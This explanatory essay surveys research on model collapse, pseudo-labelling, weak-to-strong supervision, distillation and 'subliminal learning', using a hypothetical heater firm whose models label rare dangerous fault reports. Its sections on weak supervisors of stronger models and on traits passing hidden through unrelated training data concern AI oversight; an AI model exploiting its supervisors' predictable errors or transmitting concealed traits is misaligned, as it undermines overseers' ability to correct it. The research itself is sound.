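In medicine, rare cases can matter most. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on 216,307 chest X-ray reports from a Boston hospital. The model then wrote an equal number of reports, and the next generation trained only on those. Every generation started from the original pretrained GPT-2, so the researchers could attribute any decline to the training text rather than to repeated training of the same network.

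By the fourth generation, the vocabulary had shrunk from 12,078 words to about 200. In the sample of reports the researchers analysed, masses, nodules and fractures no longer appeared. The model kept mainly the most common findings, such as pneumonia, fluid around the lungs and an enlarged heart.

Drift is unlikely to be the main cause. A finding in 1% of the reports would appear in more than 2,000 of them, and random sampling would almost never eliminate it in four rounds. The researchers generated text at a temperature of 0.7, allowed only the 50 most likely tokens at each step and applied a top-p threshold of 95%. All three settings make improbable text rarer, and errors in fitting the model may have added to the loss.

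They repeated the experiment on 790 clinical notes from several specialties. The number of different medical terms fell from 656 in the real notes to 464 after one round, then to 379, 303 and 222 over the next three. Drift probably mattered more here, because many terms in such a small collection occur only once or twice. The model's perplexity on real notes rose from 17 to 787.

The results were quite different for 1,000 notes on glaucoma patients from a hospital in Beijing. The researchers used Qwen3-8B, a newer model with 8 billion parameters, and its vocabulary grew from 11,195 words to 37,456. But the terms that distinguish one type of glaucoma from another became 78.5% less frequent. He and colleagues attribute the growth to irrelevant words from outside medicine, so a word count alone would be a misleading measure of how varied the notes were. The model's settings penalized repeated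 words, which may have led it to introduce new ones.

A separate experiment used a model that writes reports from X-rays. All 9,781 images stayed real, but the previous generation of the model wrote the reports used for training. The model's rate of reporting "no acute findings" on images with confirmed disease rose from 13.3% to 40.3%, so keeping the images real did not prevent the damage. The exact size of this increase is somewhat uncertain because other results from the experiment conflict. In one analysis, the model's detection of collapsed lungs falls from 82% to 30%, while in another it reports a collapsed lung on 95% of all images.

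#### Mixing and filtering

He and colleagues then tested remedies in a smaller loop with 5,000 reports per generation. Without real data, perplexity on real reports reached 212 after four generations, 39 times its starting value. When real reports made up a quarter of each training set, perplexity reached 8.2. It reached 6.8 when they made up half and 6.2 when they made up three quarters.

Extra synthetic data did not make up for the lack of real data. Perplexity was 347 with up to five times as many generated reports and no real ones. The researchers conclude that the extra volume worsened the results, but this is far from certain because the comparison figure of 212 had a spread of 209.

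The variety of the generated text did not recover along with perplexity. The model used only 43 different words when a quarter of its training data was real, compared with 62 when none was. A hospital that monitored only perplexity would have thought the problem was mostly solved. One likely reason the two measures differed is that perplexity depends on all the probabilities a model has learned, while its generated text contains only words that the sampling settings allow.

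Filtering increased variety but hardly changed perplexity. The filter kept the 75% of generated reports that most resembled real ones, and it favoured real reports that were unlike the rest. With real reports still making up a quarter of the data, filtering raised the vocabulary from 43 words to 93 and the density of medical terms from 49% to 65% of its original level. Because the method selected both generated and real reports, it is unclear how much of the gain came from removing poor reports and how much from keeping unusual real ones.

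Keeping real data helped less with a generator of X-ray images. The ages of the patients in its images became concentrated in the middle of the range. Training on 25% real data did not reduce this distortion, and training on 75% real data reduced it by about 25%.

#### How closely this resembles a hospital

Hospitals keep their old records when they add generated ones, and doctors continue to write new notes. A generated note is also normally about a particular patient, whereas GPT-2 received only the heading "Findings:" and generated the rest. He et al. acknowledge that they accelerated the process and that contamination may be more gradual in practice. They cite a figure of 31.5% of US hospitals having already deployed generative AI, so the runs with mixed data are a better guide to the near future than those without any real data.

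Doctors can also correct a generated note before it enters the record, but He and colleagues doubt that this would be enough. They had two doctors edit 100 generated discharge summaries until the summaries were acceptable. The doctors changed 57% of the text from a model trained on real summaries, and about 88% of the text from the third and fourth generations. The edits show how poor the text had become, but not how many errors a doctor in a hurry would let through, because these two were asked to correct everything.

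The full-replacement design is most realistic where there are no human records to keep. For example, if a new disease appears and models draft most of the notes on it from the start, a hospital's older records will contain no examples of it.

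## When the inputs are real and only the labels are model-made

Suppose the heater firm stops generating messages and uses real ones, so its current model supplies only the labels. Each year 10,000 new messages arrive, about 100 of which report a dangerous fault, and the next model trains on these messages with the labels the previous model gave them. Customers write the messages, so brown plugs can't gradually disappear from the data. A rare case can disappear only if a model mislabels it.

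This kind of loss is easier to repair because the mislabelled messages are still in the files and a person can relabel them. The loss also does not necessarily grow, since a model may pass on exactly the labels it learned, including the mistakes, for any number of generations. Whether this happens depends on how much noise the labels contain, how much data each model gets and how the firm turns a model's probabilities into labels.

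### Regression on relabelled data

The simplest case is linear regression. Suppose the firm predicts repair costs from d features of each message, and the true cost is a weighted sum of these features plus random noise with variance σ². The first model estimates the weights from T messages with real costs. It then predicts costs for T new messages. The firm adds noise with the same variance to these predictions and trains the second model only on the resulting labels.

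The labels in each round are the previous model's predictions plus noise. With more messages than features, least squares recovers the previous weights exactly, apart from an error caused by the new noise. The weights of the n-th model are therefore the true weights plus n separate errors, one from each round. These errors are uncorrelated and average zero, so their expected squares add up. If the features are independent and follow a standard bell curve, each contributes σ²d/(T − d − 1), and the n-th model's expected squared error is

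n × σ²d/(T − d − 1)

Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe (2024), in *Model Collapse Demystified*, prove a more general version for large samples. The n models that produce labels each train on T₀ examples with noise σ₀², and a final model trains on T examples with noise σ²:

error ≈ σ²d/(T − d) + n × σ₀²d/(T₀ − d)

A larger final training set shrinks only the first term.

If the firm keeps all its labels, the newest batch makes up one n-th of the data. The old weights already fit the earlier labels as well as any weights can, and the new labels differ from the old weights' predictions only by noise. The weights therefore move by about one n-th of the error they would have picked up from the new batch alone, which adds only 1/n² as much to the squared error. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* derives the total:

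σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64). The proof uses the same inputs, relabeled in every round, but the argument also works for fresh inputs, where the error is slightly smaller.

The table below shows the approximate error as a share of the noise variance, for 1,000 messages per round and ten features. In the middle column, the n-th model trains on n × 1,000 labels, all made by the previous model.

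| Model | Labels replaced | Replaced by ever larger batches | Labels accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10th | 10% | 2.9% | 1.6% |
| 100th | 101% | 5.2% | 1.7% |

Larger batches slow the growth greatly, but the error still rises with the logarithm of n, and only keeping the older labels stops it. If the real signal is as strong as the noise, then after about 99 generations the model that trains on replaced labels is no better than one that predicts the average cost for every message. As Schaeffer and colleagues note, some definitions of collapse cover this case, because the error grows without limit, while others don't, because the variance never vanishes.

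The average error over all messages again hides the error on rare ones. An even simpler model would learn one average cost for each kind of message. In each round, noise adds an expected squared error of σ²/m to a kind with m examples, which is 1% of σ² for the 100 dangerous messages and 0.01% for the other 9,900. After ten rounds of replacement, the errors are 10% and 0.1% of σ².

All this growth comes from noise in the labels. If the firm uses each model's best prediction as the label and has more messages than features, every model is an exact copy of the one before. With fewer messages than features, the data can't determine all the weights, and each model loses part of the signal even without noise. Dohmatob and colleagues simulated this with 300 features and 150 examples per round. Each fit then keeps on average half the squared length of the weights, so about a thousandth is left after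 ten rounds of fresh inputs. If every round uses the same inputs, the loss occurs only once.

A penalty on large weights, which developers often use to prevent overfitting, can have a similar effect. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* describes a result by Mobahi and colleagues in which each model learns from the previous model's noiseless predictions. The penalty helps at first by reducing overfitting, but the predictions eventually shrink to zero.

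Several firms might also label data for one another. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) proves for linear regression that, if the models are of comparable quality, whether a model collapses depends only on its place in the network of which models learn from which. If one model is much worse than the others, for instance because it had far fewer real examples, the paper predicts that a model trained on its outputs will collapse whatever the shape of the network.

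### A copied boundary and a shrinking one

Classification has the same two outcomes. The firm's teacher finds 60 of the 100 dangerous messages. A student that copies the teacher's boundary between the two labels will also find 60 of next year's 100, and so will its successors. But if each student also misses 40% of the messages that its teacher would have found, the first finds 36, the second about 22 and the third about 13.

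A student can copy the teacher's boundary if the teacher's labels follow a pattern the student can recognise and the student has enough examples of it. If the teacher misses exactly the calmly worded messages, a capable student can learn to miss the same ones and no others. If the misses are scattered at random, the student may even find more than 60. The number falls from one generation to the next only if each generation adds new misses of its own. A shortage of examples could cause this, because 60 messages labelled "urgent" may be too few to cover all the ways customers describe a fault, and the next student has only 36.

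The firm can also lose rare cases by keeping only the teacher's most probable label for each message. Suppose the phrase "a slight smell" appears in 20 of the 100 dangerous messages and in 99 of the 9,900 others. If the phrase is the only clue, an accurate teacher gives each of these 119 messages a 17% chance of being urgent. The firm then labels all of them "routine", including the 20 dangerous ones, even though the teacher's probabilities are right.

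The firm could instead train the student on the probabilities, which would preserve the 17%. Sampling each label from those probabilities would also keep about 20 "urgent" labels, but around 17 of them would be on harmless messages.

Because dangerous messages are rare, the clues in a message must favour danger by more than 99 to 1 before "urgent" becomes the more probable label. In the teacher's labels, only 60 messages are marked "urgent", which raises that threshold to 166 to 1. A student that can't reproduce the teacher's boundary exactly must weigh uncertain clues again, and the higher threshold means it starts with a stronger bias towards "routine" than its teacher had.

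Some methods update the labels continuously during training, which can lock in early mistakes. Liu, Desrosiers and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Segmentation with mixed supervision*, using models that outline organs on medical scans. By their formula, if a model gives a label a probability of 51%, training on the most probable label pushes it towards certainty with a force of 0.49. They prefer to minimise entropy, a measure of a prediction's uncertainty. This reduces the force at 51% to only 0.01, so the real labels dominate until the model's predictions are better supported.

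### Confidence cut-offs and their corrections

Developers often discard pseudo-labels below some level of confidence. This removes many mistakes, but it can also remove a rare class. Suppose 25 of the teacher's 60 "urgent" labels and 9,500 of its 9,940 "routine" labels have a confidence above 90%. A 90% cut-off discards 58% of the "urgent" labels and 4% of the "routine" ones, and the urgent share falls from 0.6% to about 0.26%. The cut-off does some good if the teacher had low confidence in its wrong labels for the 40 dangerous messages, because the filter then discards those labels too.

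One response is to set a separate cut-off for each class. Vandeghen, Louppe and Van Droogenbroeck (2022), in *Adaptive Self-Training for Object Detection*, note that earlier detectors used a single cut-off between 0.5 and 0.9, which their developers usually found by trial and error. Their method sorts each class's confidence scores between 0.5 and 1 into 21 bins and places the cut-off at the emptiest one. It also gives labels just above the cut-off less weight in training. Separate cut-offs can retain correct labels in a class where those labels have modest scores, but the method still discards any object that the teacher scores below 0.5.

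#### What the older image studies found

Much of the research on this problem comes from *semi-supervised learning*, where a model trains on a small set of human labels and a large unlabelled set to which it assigns pseudo-labels. *The Rich Get Richer* (Zhu, Luo and Liu, 2021) showed that the classes a model already recognises well tend to gain most. In one test, a model had 25 labelled photographs for each of ten classes. Its accuracy on automobiles started high and kept improving, while its accuracy on dogs stayed low. When five of the classes had only 12 labelled photographs each, accuracy on dogs fell during training.

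Their explanation is that a well-recognised class gets mostly correct pseudo-labels, while a poorly recognised one gets many wrong ones, and training then reinforces both. Their theory covers a single round of relabelling, which they call a worst case because methods that keep updating the pseudo-labels may correct some of them. The result therefore doesn't imply that the gap widens in every further round.

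Wei, Sohn and colleagues (2021) measured what happens to rare classes more directly in *CReST*. They used a version of the same photographs in which the most common class had 100 times as many pictures as the rarest, and kept the human labels for only a tenth of them, which left about five labelled pictures of the rarest class. A standard method, FixMatch, correctly identified 98.5% of the pictures in the most common class but 8.4% of those in the rarest (its *recall*). When it labelled a picture as the rarest class, it was right 97.7% of the time (its *precision*).

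So the model seldom used the rare label, but was nearly always right when it did. Wei and colleagues took advantage of this when they added pseudo-labelled pictures to the training set. They kept every picture that the model assigned to the rarest class, but only a fraction of those it assigned to common ones. They then trained a new model and repeated the process for up to 15 generations.

The high precision is partly due to the test set, which had the same number of pictures in every class. The rarest class made up less than half a percent of the unlabelled pool, so even a very low rate of false alarms would noticeably reduce precision there. If the false alarms came evenly from all other classes, precision would be only about 60%. The method still raised average accuracy across the classes from 59.7% to 64.1% under an even stronger imbalance of 200 to 1.

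It rose to 67.7% with a further correction, which compares the model's average predictions with the class shares in the human labels. At the heater firm, people might label 1% of a sample "urgent" while the model does so for only 0.6%. The correction multiplies the probability of "urgent" by 1/0.6 and that of "routine" by 99/99.4, then rescales them. A message with a 40% chance of being urgent moves to 53%, so its label changes from "routine" to "urgent". Wei and colleagues also found it useful to push the predictions past the real shares towards equal ones, but gradually, because a strong push in early generations produces too many false alarms.

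A simpler correction gives each rare example more weight in training. If the firm counted every dangerous message 99 times, its model would label all 119 messages that mention a slight smell as "urgent", and only 20 of those labels would be right. Reweighting can also fail when examples are very scarce. *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?* (Yousefiramandi and Cooney, 2026) tested it on 165 human-labeled patents, where 58 of the 64 possible labels had only two or three examples. Reweighting raised F1, a score that combines precision and recall, from 0.120 to 0.386 for one model and lowered it from 0.314 to 0.079 for another.

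These corrections change how often a model uses the rare label, but none of them can identify the 40 calmly worded messages if the teacher is confident they are routine. The information about which messages deserve the label still has to come from the teacher or a person.

### Language models as annotators

Recent studies test these problems with language models as teachers, though mostly in a single round. Ventirozos, Nteka and colleagues (2026) had a Gemini model label *Auto-Features*, a collection of car adverts, by matching phrases in each advert to the roughly 150 features in that car's catalogue. They first checked that the model agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another. But the model and the annotators made identical choices in 82% of cases where a phrase matched no feature, 74% where it matched one, and only 14% where it matched four or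 more. After an audit, the researchers attributed many of those disagreements to human mistakes.

They then trained a student with 4 billion parameters on the Gemini labels and tested it on 210 adverts that people had labelled. The student reached an F1 of 55.2%, while the teacher's labels reached 70.2%. This gap overstates what the student lost, because people had already marked the relevant phrases for the teacher, which only had to match them to features. The student had to find the phrases as well. About a third of the student's apparent errors in a sample of 60 also came from the human labels.

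The student did worse on rarer features. For comparison, the researchers had trained the same model on a mixture of human and Gemini labels:

| Examples of the feature in training | Gemini labels only | Human and Gemini labels |
|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | 78.5% | 85.1% |
| 10–49 | 71.1% | 73.4% |
| 1–9 | 57.8% | 65.6% |
| None | 43.2% | 54.5% |

The difference is largest for features that were missing from the training data. This is only weak evidence that model-made labels work worst for rare cases, because the two models were tested on different data. About 65% of the labels in the second test came from Gemini, which favours a model that has learned to label as Gemini does. Both models also did worse on rare features, so scarcity explains much of the pattern regardless of who made the labels. We would need the teacher's score for each of these groups to tell whether the student lost rare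 features that its teacher had found.

Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) report a clearer loss in *Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques*. They trained a classifier to predict which attack techniques a software vulnerability makes possible, adding 984 examples labelled by a 122-billion-parameter language model to 972 labelled by experts. The model's labels agreed only moderately with the experts' (F1 of 0.39), and it found only 36% of the techniques the experts had listed.

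The extra model-made labels roughly doubled the training set. F1 over all decisions, which mostly reflects common techniques, rose from 0.410 to 0.427, a change that could be due to chance. The average F1 per technique, which weights rare and common techniques equally, fell from 0.177 to 0.151. Increasing the number of expert labels from 243 to 972 had raised this average from 0.114 to 0.177.

Small effects like these are easy to get wrong. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's first comparison suggested that the model's labels did harm. A second comparison, with five runs per condition, suggested that they helped, but the benefit disappeared when they repeated it. They had been choosing the best version of each model by its score on a test set of only 119 examples. The figures above come from a corrected procedure. They show that this teacher's labels were too poor to help with rare techniques, but a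 teacher that agreed better with the experts might help.

Models can help more with rare labels when they write new examples for them, but those inputs are no longer real. Yousefiramandi and Cooney had language models write patent texts to match given sets of labels. Adding the best set of generated texts to the 165 real patents raised F1 from 0.120 to 0.702. Repeating the real patents gave 0.678, so most of this gain came from having more training examples. For a second classifier, the generated texts helped far more than repetition, with an F1 of 0.622 compared with 0.354.

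The gain at this size was about 0.4 for both rare and common labels. Rare labels benefited more only when the researchers started from all 9,566 real patents. Overall F1 then rose only from 0.876 to 0.883, but the average across labels rose from 0.646 to 0.702. Generated examples can therefore help with rare labels even when common labels have plenty of real data. But they were a poor substitute for real patents, and a classifier trained on generated texts alone reached only 0.290.

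### Evidence over several generations

A literature search found no study that tracks recall on rare classes over several generations of relabelling with current language models, although one may exist. Wei and colleagues ran many generations, but with small image classifiers, a fixed set of human labels and a method designed to protect rare classes.

An experiment by He and colleagues comes closer to this case because it used real chest X-rays with model-written reports. Their model came to miss confirmed disease far more often. This looks more like the model recognizing a shrinking range of disease than copying its labeler's boundary between disease and health, but a written report leaves more room for error than a choice between fixed labels.

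*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) studied language models trained repeatedly on synthetic versions of short biographies. Gaps between demographic groups widened even as perplexity improved, and they widened most when models repeatedly trained on their own output. The models also rewrote the biographies, so the gaps could have widened because of changes in the text rather than wrong labels. It is still unknown whether a current language model that labels the firm's real messages year after year would keep finding 60 dangerous faults or fall to 22.

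## Which teacher errors a student copies and which it corrects

A student can become more accurate than the teacher that labelled all of its training data. This happens when the teacher is mostly right and its mistakes follow no pattern the student can learn.

### Scattered and systematic errors

Suppose a teacher flips each label with probability e, whatever the message contains. If a message has a probability q of being urgent, the probability that the teacher labels it "urgent" becomes

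e + (1 − 2e)q

For any e below one half, this probability exceeds 50% exactly when q does. With enough examples, the best rule for guessing the teacher's labels is therefore also the best rule for guessing the true ones. The teacher's errors change only the probabilities, so at e = 10%, a message with a 1% chance of being urgent appears to have a 10.8% chance.

*Weighted Distillation with Unlabeled Examples* (Iliopoulos, Kontonis and colleagues, 2022) describes a more general teacher, which gives a wrong label with a probability p(x) that depends on the input x. If there are two labels and each input has one correct label, the best guess at this teacher's label is correct wherever p(x) is below one half and wrong wherever it is above, including in a blind spot, where p(x) is close to 1.

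Suppose 1,000 of the heater firm's 10,000 messages mention a fireplace, and all of these are routine. One teacher mislabels a random 10% of all messages. Another labels every fireplace message "urgent" and gets everything else right. The student can tell the kinds of message apart and gives each kind the label its teacher used most often for that kind.

| | Errors scattered | Errors all on fireplaces |
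|---|---|---|
| Teacher's accuracy overall | 90% | 90% |
| Teacher's accuracy on fireplaces | 90% | 0% |
| Student's accuracy on fireplaces | 100% | 0% |
| Student's accuracy overall | 100% | 90% |

A student of this kind can also make more errors than its teacher. Suppose the student can't tell which messages about fireplaces the teacher has mislabeled. If the teacher mislabels 40% of them, the student gets them all right, but if the teacher mislabels 60%, the student gets them all wrong.

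There is no such threshold when the labels are numbers. If a teacher overestimates the cost of fireplace repairs by 50 euros on average, the student learns the 50-euro overestimate, while the variation around it averages out. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) describes how a student can do better with a teacher's predictions than with the original data, because the predictions contain less noise, but can inherit the teacher's bias however much data it has.

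Whether a student copies an error also depends on what the student can represent. If the teacher overestimates costs in messages sent at weekends, a student that never sees the date can't reproduce that pattern. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives an exact formula for a class of linear students, in which the student's squared error is the error it would make with perfect labels plus the part of the teacher's error that it can represent. In one example, teachers with an average squared error of 5 produce a student with an error of either 3 or 6. This happens, for instance, if the student's error with perfect labels is 2 and the teacher's error splits into parts of 4 and 1, of which the student can represent only one.

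The firm can't tell from the labels which case it is in. Li and Cai construct two situations with identical inputs, teacher labels and student predictions. In one, the student's squared error is 1 higher than the teacher's, and in the other it is 3 lower. Only held-out ground truth can distinguish them. Comparing several teachers doesn't solve the problem either, because an error they all share doesn't show up as a disagreement.

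### What limits the correction

Even scattered errors do the most damage to rare kinds of example, because a student needs several examples of a kind before the right labels reliably outnumber the wrong ones. If the teacher mislabels 10% of examples at random, a kind with one example has a 10% chance of a wrong label. The chance that most of the labels are wrong is 2.8% with three examples and 0.9% with five. If the teacher mislabels 40%, that chance is still 32% with five examples and 15% with 25.

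Random errors can also outnumber the correct uses of a rare label. Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages are dangerous and should be labelled "urgent", and the teacher flips 10% of all labels at random. It then labels 90 dangerous messages and 990 others "urgent", so only one in twelve of those labels is right. A student with unlimited data could still learn to identify the dangerous messages, but one with limited data may not have enough examples to separate them from the rest.

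Large networks can also memorise individual labels, including wrong ones. Iliopoulos and colleagues trained a teacher on 7,500 labelled photographs and had it label another 40,500. A student did considerably better when they removed the photographs that the teacher had mislabelled. The student had therefore not corrected every error by itself, though this test doesn't distinguish memorised wrong labels from a learned bias.

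In practice nobody knows which labels to remove. Iliopoulos and colleagues instead use a small set of true labels to estimate p(x), the probability that the teacher mislabels example x, and give less weight to examples with doubtful labels. Their estimate relies on how confident the teacher and student are, so it can miss a rare kind of example that both models confidently mislabel.

Which errors a student copies also depends on its own ability. Experiments with language models have mostly found that more capable students copy fewer of the teacher's errors. In principle they could copy more, because mistakes that look random to a person may follow a pattern that a capable model can detect.

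### Strong students with weak teachers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) as a stand-in for people supervising models more capable than themselves. They fine-tuned a small model on true labels and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned one copy of a larger pretrained model on those labels and, for comparison, another copy on true labels.

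The study's main measure is how much of the performance gap between the small teacher and a large model trained on true labels the student closes. In an image test, the teacher was right 56.6% of the time, the student 64.2% and the large model trained on true labels 74.9%. The student closed 7.6 points of the 18.3-point gap, or 42%.

On 22 language tasks, a GPT-4 model trained by a GPT-2-level teacher typically recovered about half the gap. Students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. These models are now several generations old, so the exact shares matter less than the tests of where the gains came from.

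The students still copied many mistakes. They often agreed with their teacher more frequently than the teacher was right, which is only possible if they shared some of its errors. Suppose a teacher is right on 70% of cases, its student on 75%, and the two agree on 80%. With two possible labels, both are wrong on

(80 − 70 − 75 + 100) / 2 = 17.5%

of cases. The student has then copied 17.5 of the teacher's 30 points of error, corrected the other 12.5 and added 7.5 of its own. A student can therefore beat its teacher while copying more than half of its mistakes.

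Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to copy them. Longer training led students to copy more errors. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the examples. On language tasks, stopping when accuracy peaked would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding the peak requires true labels. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) suggests that the student has difficult skills from pretraining that the teacher lacks, and that too much training on the teacher's labels can make the student forget them.

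Burns and colleagues also tried rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the teacher's labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the recovered share from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student copied fewer errors. When the student was small, the method did slightly worse than ordinary training.

#### Labels with equal accuracy and different errors

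The most direct evidence on scattered and systematic errors comes from a smaller test in the same paper. Burns and colleagues trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal representation of science questions. The teachers could use only some of the features and the student could use all of them, so it could reproduce any teacher's mistakes exactly. The student copied the mistakes and barely improved on its teachers. When the researchers instead flipped true labels at random until they were as inaccurate as the teachers' labels, the student became substantially more accurate than the labels it was trained on.

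They then randomly flipped some of the labels from a teacher that used 300 features. The student was roughly as accurate as this teacher had been before the flips. It had removed the random errors but kept the teacher's own, as expected from the arithmetic.

In another test, Burns and colleagues made copying trivial by adding the teacher's opinion to the end of every question. Students then recovered only 0.2% of the gap on average, compared with about 20% on the original tasks. Rewarding confidence raised this to 4.6%. Teacher errors on real tasks fall somewhere between these easily copied errors and random noise, and Burns and colleagues warn that future models may be much better at predicting their supervisors' mistakes.

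#### Later explanations

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines how a student with 60% accuracy can reach 75% by learning from a teacher with 70%, and attributes the gain to differences in what the two models have learned. The paper tests this explanation with 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. Li and Cai cite it as evidence that the gain depends on both the teacher's accuracy and how well the two models complement each other. In Li and Cai's simulations, the correlation between a teacher's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 for unstructured errors and 0.34 for structured ones.

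*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) compares the internal representations of the strong and weak models to find what only the strong one can learn. The resulting measure predicted trends in student performance for 52 language models on five tasks, without using any true labels. This is consistent with Li and Cai's result that labels alone are not enough, because the prediction also relies on assumptions about the two models.

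*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) surveys other theories, in which the student has more capacity, stronger protection against overfitting or a shorter training run. In all of these accounts, the student has some advantage that lets it resist the teacher's errors. A large model might correct the label on a calmly worded fault report because it has read elsewhere that a brown plug is a fire risk, but it has no such advantage with a fault specific to the firm's newest heater.

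### Gains on average, losses for a minority

Burns and colleagues balanced the labels in their language tasks, so we can learn little about rare cases from their results. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) examined students and teachers on data with groups of unequal size in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* One of their four image datasets shows water birds mostly in front of water and land birds mostly in front of land. The exceptions make up 5% of the training pictures, and a model that relies on the background gets them wrong.

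The theory concerns regression and compares the minority's share of the teacher's training data with its share of the student's. If the shares are equal, the student outperforms its teacher once it has enough labels. If they differ, the student may do worse than the teacher even with unlimited labels, and when the two models represent the groups very differently, the added error grows with the square of the difference in shares. Roughly, the student learns the teacher's average behaviour over the student's mix of groups, and that average is most accurate when the mix matches the teacher's training data.

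The image tests showed the same pattern. Adding minority pictures to the student's data helped when the teacher had trained on balanced groups. When the teacher had trained on the original, unequal groups, students beat their teachers on all four collections, but the gain shrank as the researchers made the student's data more balanced. Gathering more messages about dangerous faults may therefore achieve little if the teacher that labels them handles them badly.

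Liu and colleagues also retrained each student on the examples where it was most confident, using a loss function that reduces the influence of wrong labels. This improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons and raised accuracy on the worst group of birds by a relative 21% or so. With a biased teacher and balanced student data, the student did better on minority pictures even though the confident examples contained fewer of them.

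#### Distillation

In *distillation*, a student learns to match a teacher's probabilities, often alongside the true labels. *Teacher's pet* (Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2021) compared distilled students with the same networks trained on true labels alone. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, distillation between two networks of equal size raised average accuracy by 0.42 percentage points but lowered average accuracy on the ten worst classes by 2.6 points. The ten worst classes were identified separately for each model, so they may differ.

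The researchers found a similar split when they used distillation to predict income from census data. Accuracy rose by 3.1 points overall but fell by 5.9 points for Asian men and 2.4 points for Black women.

Distillation didn't always harm the weakest classes. On an easier dataset with ten classes, it improved accuracy on even the worst class, including when the researchers made some classes 100 times rarer than others. On a dataset with 100 classes and the same imbalance, distillation raised average accuracy from 43.2% to 45.4% but lowered accuracy on the ten worst classes from 2.3% to 0.9%. Rarity alone therefore doesn't determine whether a class suffers. A few examples may be enough if the class is easy to recognise.

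Lukasik and colleagues trace the harm to confident mistakes. They sorted the 100 classes into ten groups by the teacher's accuracy. In five groups, the teacher on average gave some wrong class a higher probability than the right one, and the student generally did even worse than the teacher. This would be expected if a student that is given mostly the same wrong label learns to predict that label almost every time.

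Their remedy relies less on the teacher for classes where the teacher does badly on held-out labels. In the test with 100 classes of unequal size, this raised accuracy on the ten worst classes to 4.2% and average accuracy to 48.6%. It did not improve accuracy on the hardest classes of a version of ImageNet with unequal class sizes, where there were very few examples for judging the teacher.

Distillation can also undo earlier efforts to reduce a teacher's biases. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) tested eight methods that make models rely less on misleading clues such as image backgrounds. Students often relied on these clues more than their teachers did. The benefits carried over best when teacher and student were similar in size.

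### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The student errors described so far came from labels on the same kinds of cases. In *subliminal learning*, a student picks up a trait from training data that seems unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect, and *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers give a teacher a trait, such as a preference for cats, and have it continue sequences of numbers. They fine-tune a student on these sequences and then ask it about animals. The student favours cats more than it did before the fine-tuning.

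Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student shared a starting model, but not when their starting weights were independent. A linear approximation suggests why. Suppose further training changed the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ from the shared start. On any text, the outputs of the teacher and the untrained student then differ by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how the outputs respond to small weight changes. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. The inner product of this direction with Δ is |JΔ|², which is never negative, so a small enough step can't move the student away from the teacher's change, whatever the text is about.

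This argument explains why a shared start helps but does not prove that it is necessary. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that it is, because a student with a different start would not connect the same shift in the numbers with the same preference. Tang, Anand and Paulo have since found exceptions (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 2026). They gave small Pythia language models a preference for an animal, trained students on the models' number sequences, and compared these students with controls trained on numbers from models without the preference.

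| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median rise among these students |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The rise is in the probability that the student names the animal. Transfer therefore doesn't require a shared start, though a shared start makes a large difference when the student learns from numbers. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models also tended to require long training that made the students worse at language in general.

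Whether the teacher and student are copies of the same model matters less when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. Tang and colleagues had students write ordinary text and learn from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, much as DeepSeek-V4's developers did to combine their specialist models. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. The text didn't mention bears, but the training signal still included the teacher's probabilities for the word "bear". In a related test with animal names removed from the training signal, almost none of the preference passed from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one, though some still passed between copies of the same model.

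Number sequences carry a less obvious signal. Tang and colleagues generated artificial sequences that matched only how often the teacher used each number. These transferred 40% to 92% of the preference in the Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in a second family of models. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that other researchers have found that most of the effect depends on the few positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens.

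Removing a teacher's bad labels may therefore not remove all of its influence. If the heater firm has people relabel every message about a fault and the teacher labels only the rest, the student could still learn some of the teacher's tendencies from those other labels, especially if both models come from the same starting model.

This doesn't mean the student would also start to overlook calmly worded faults. Most of these experiments implant a strong preference and measure how often the student expresses it, whereas a blind spot is a failure to recognise something. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* notes that studies of this kind can't show whether the student acquires the preference itself or only the concept of the preferred thing. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that training can also strengthen traits related to the teacher's own, so the transfer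 can be imprecise.

Two models trained from the same starting model may also share a blind spot that neither learned from the other. To detect a transfer, the firm would need true labels for the calmly worded messages and a control student trained from the same starting model on labels from a teacher without the blind spot.

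## When a score decides which outputs are kept

A grader can change what a student learns without writing any labels, by keeping some kinds of output more often than others. Suppose the heater firm goes back to training on generated messages, but a grader now screens them first. In 5% of the messages, the customer writes in a second language. The grader tends to score fluent text higher, so it accepts 60% of the second-language messages and 90% of the rest.

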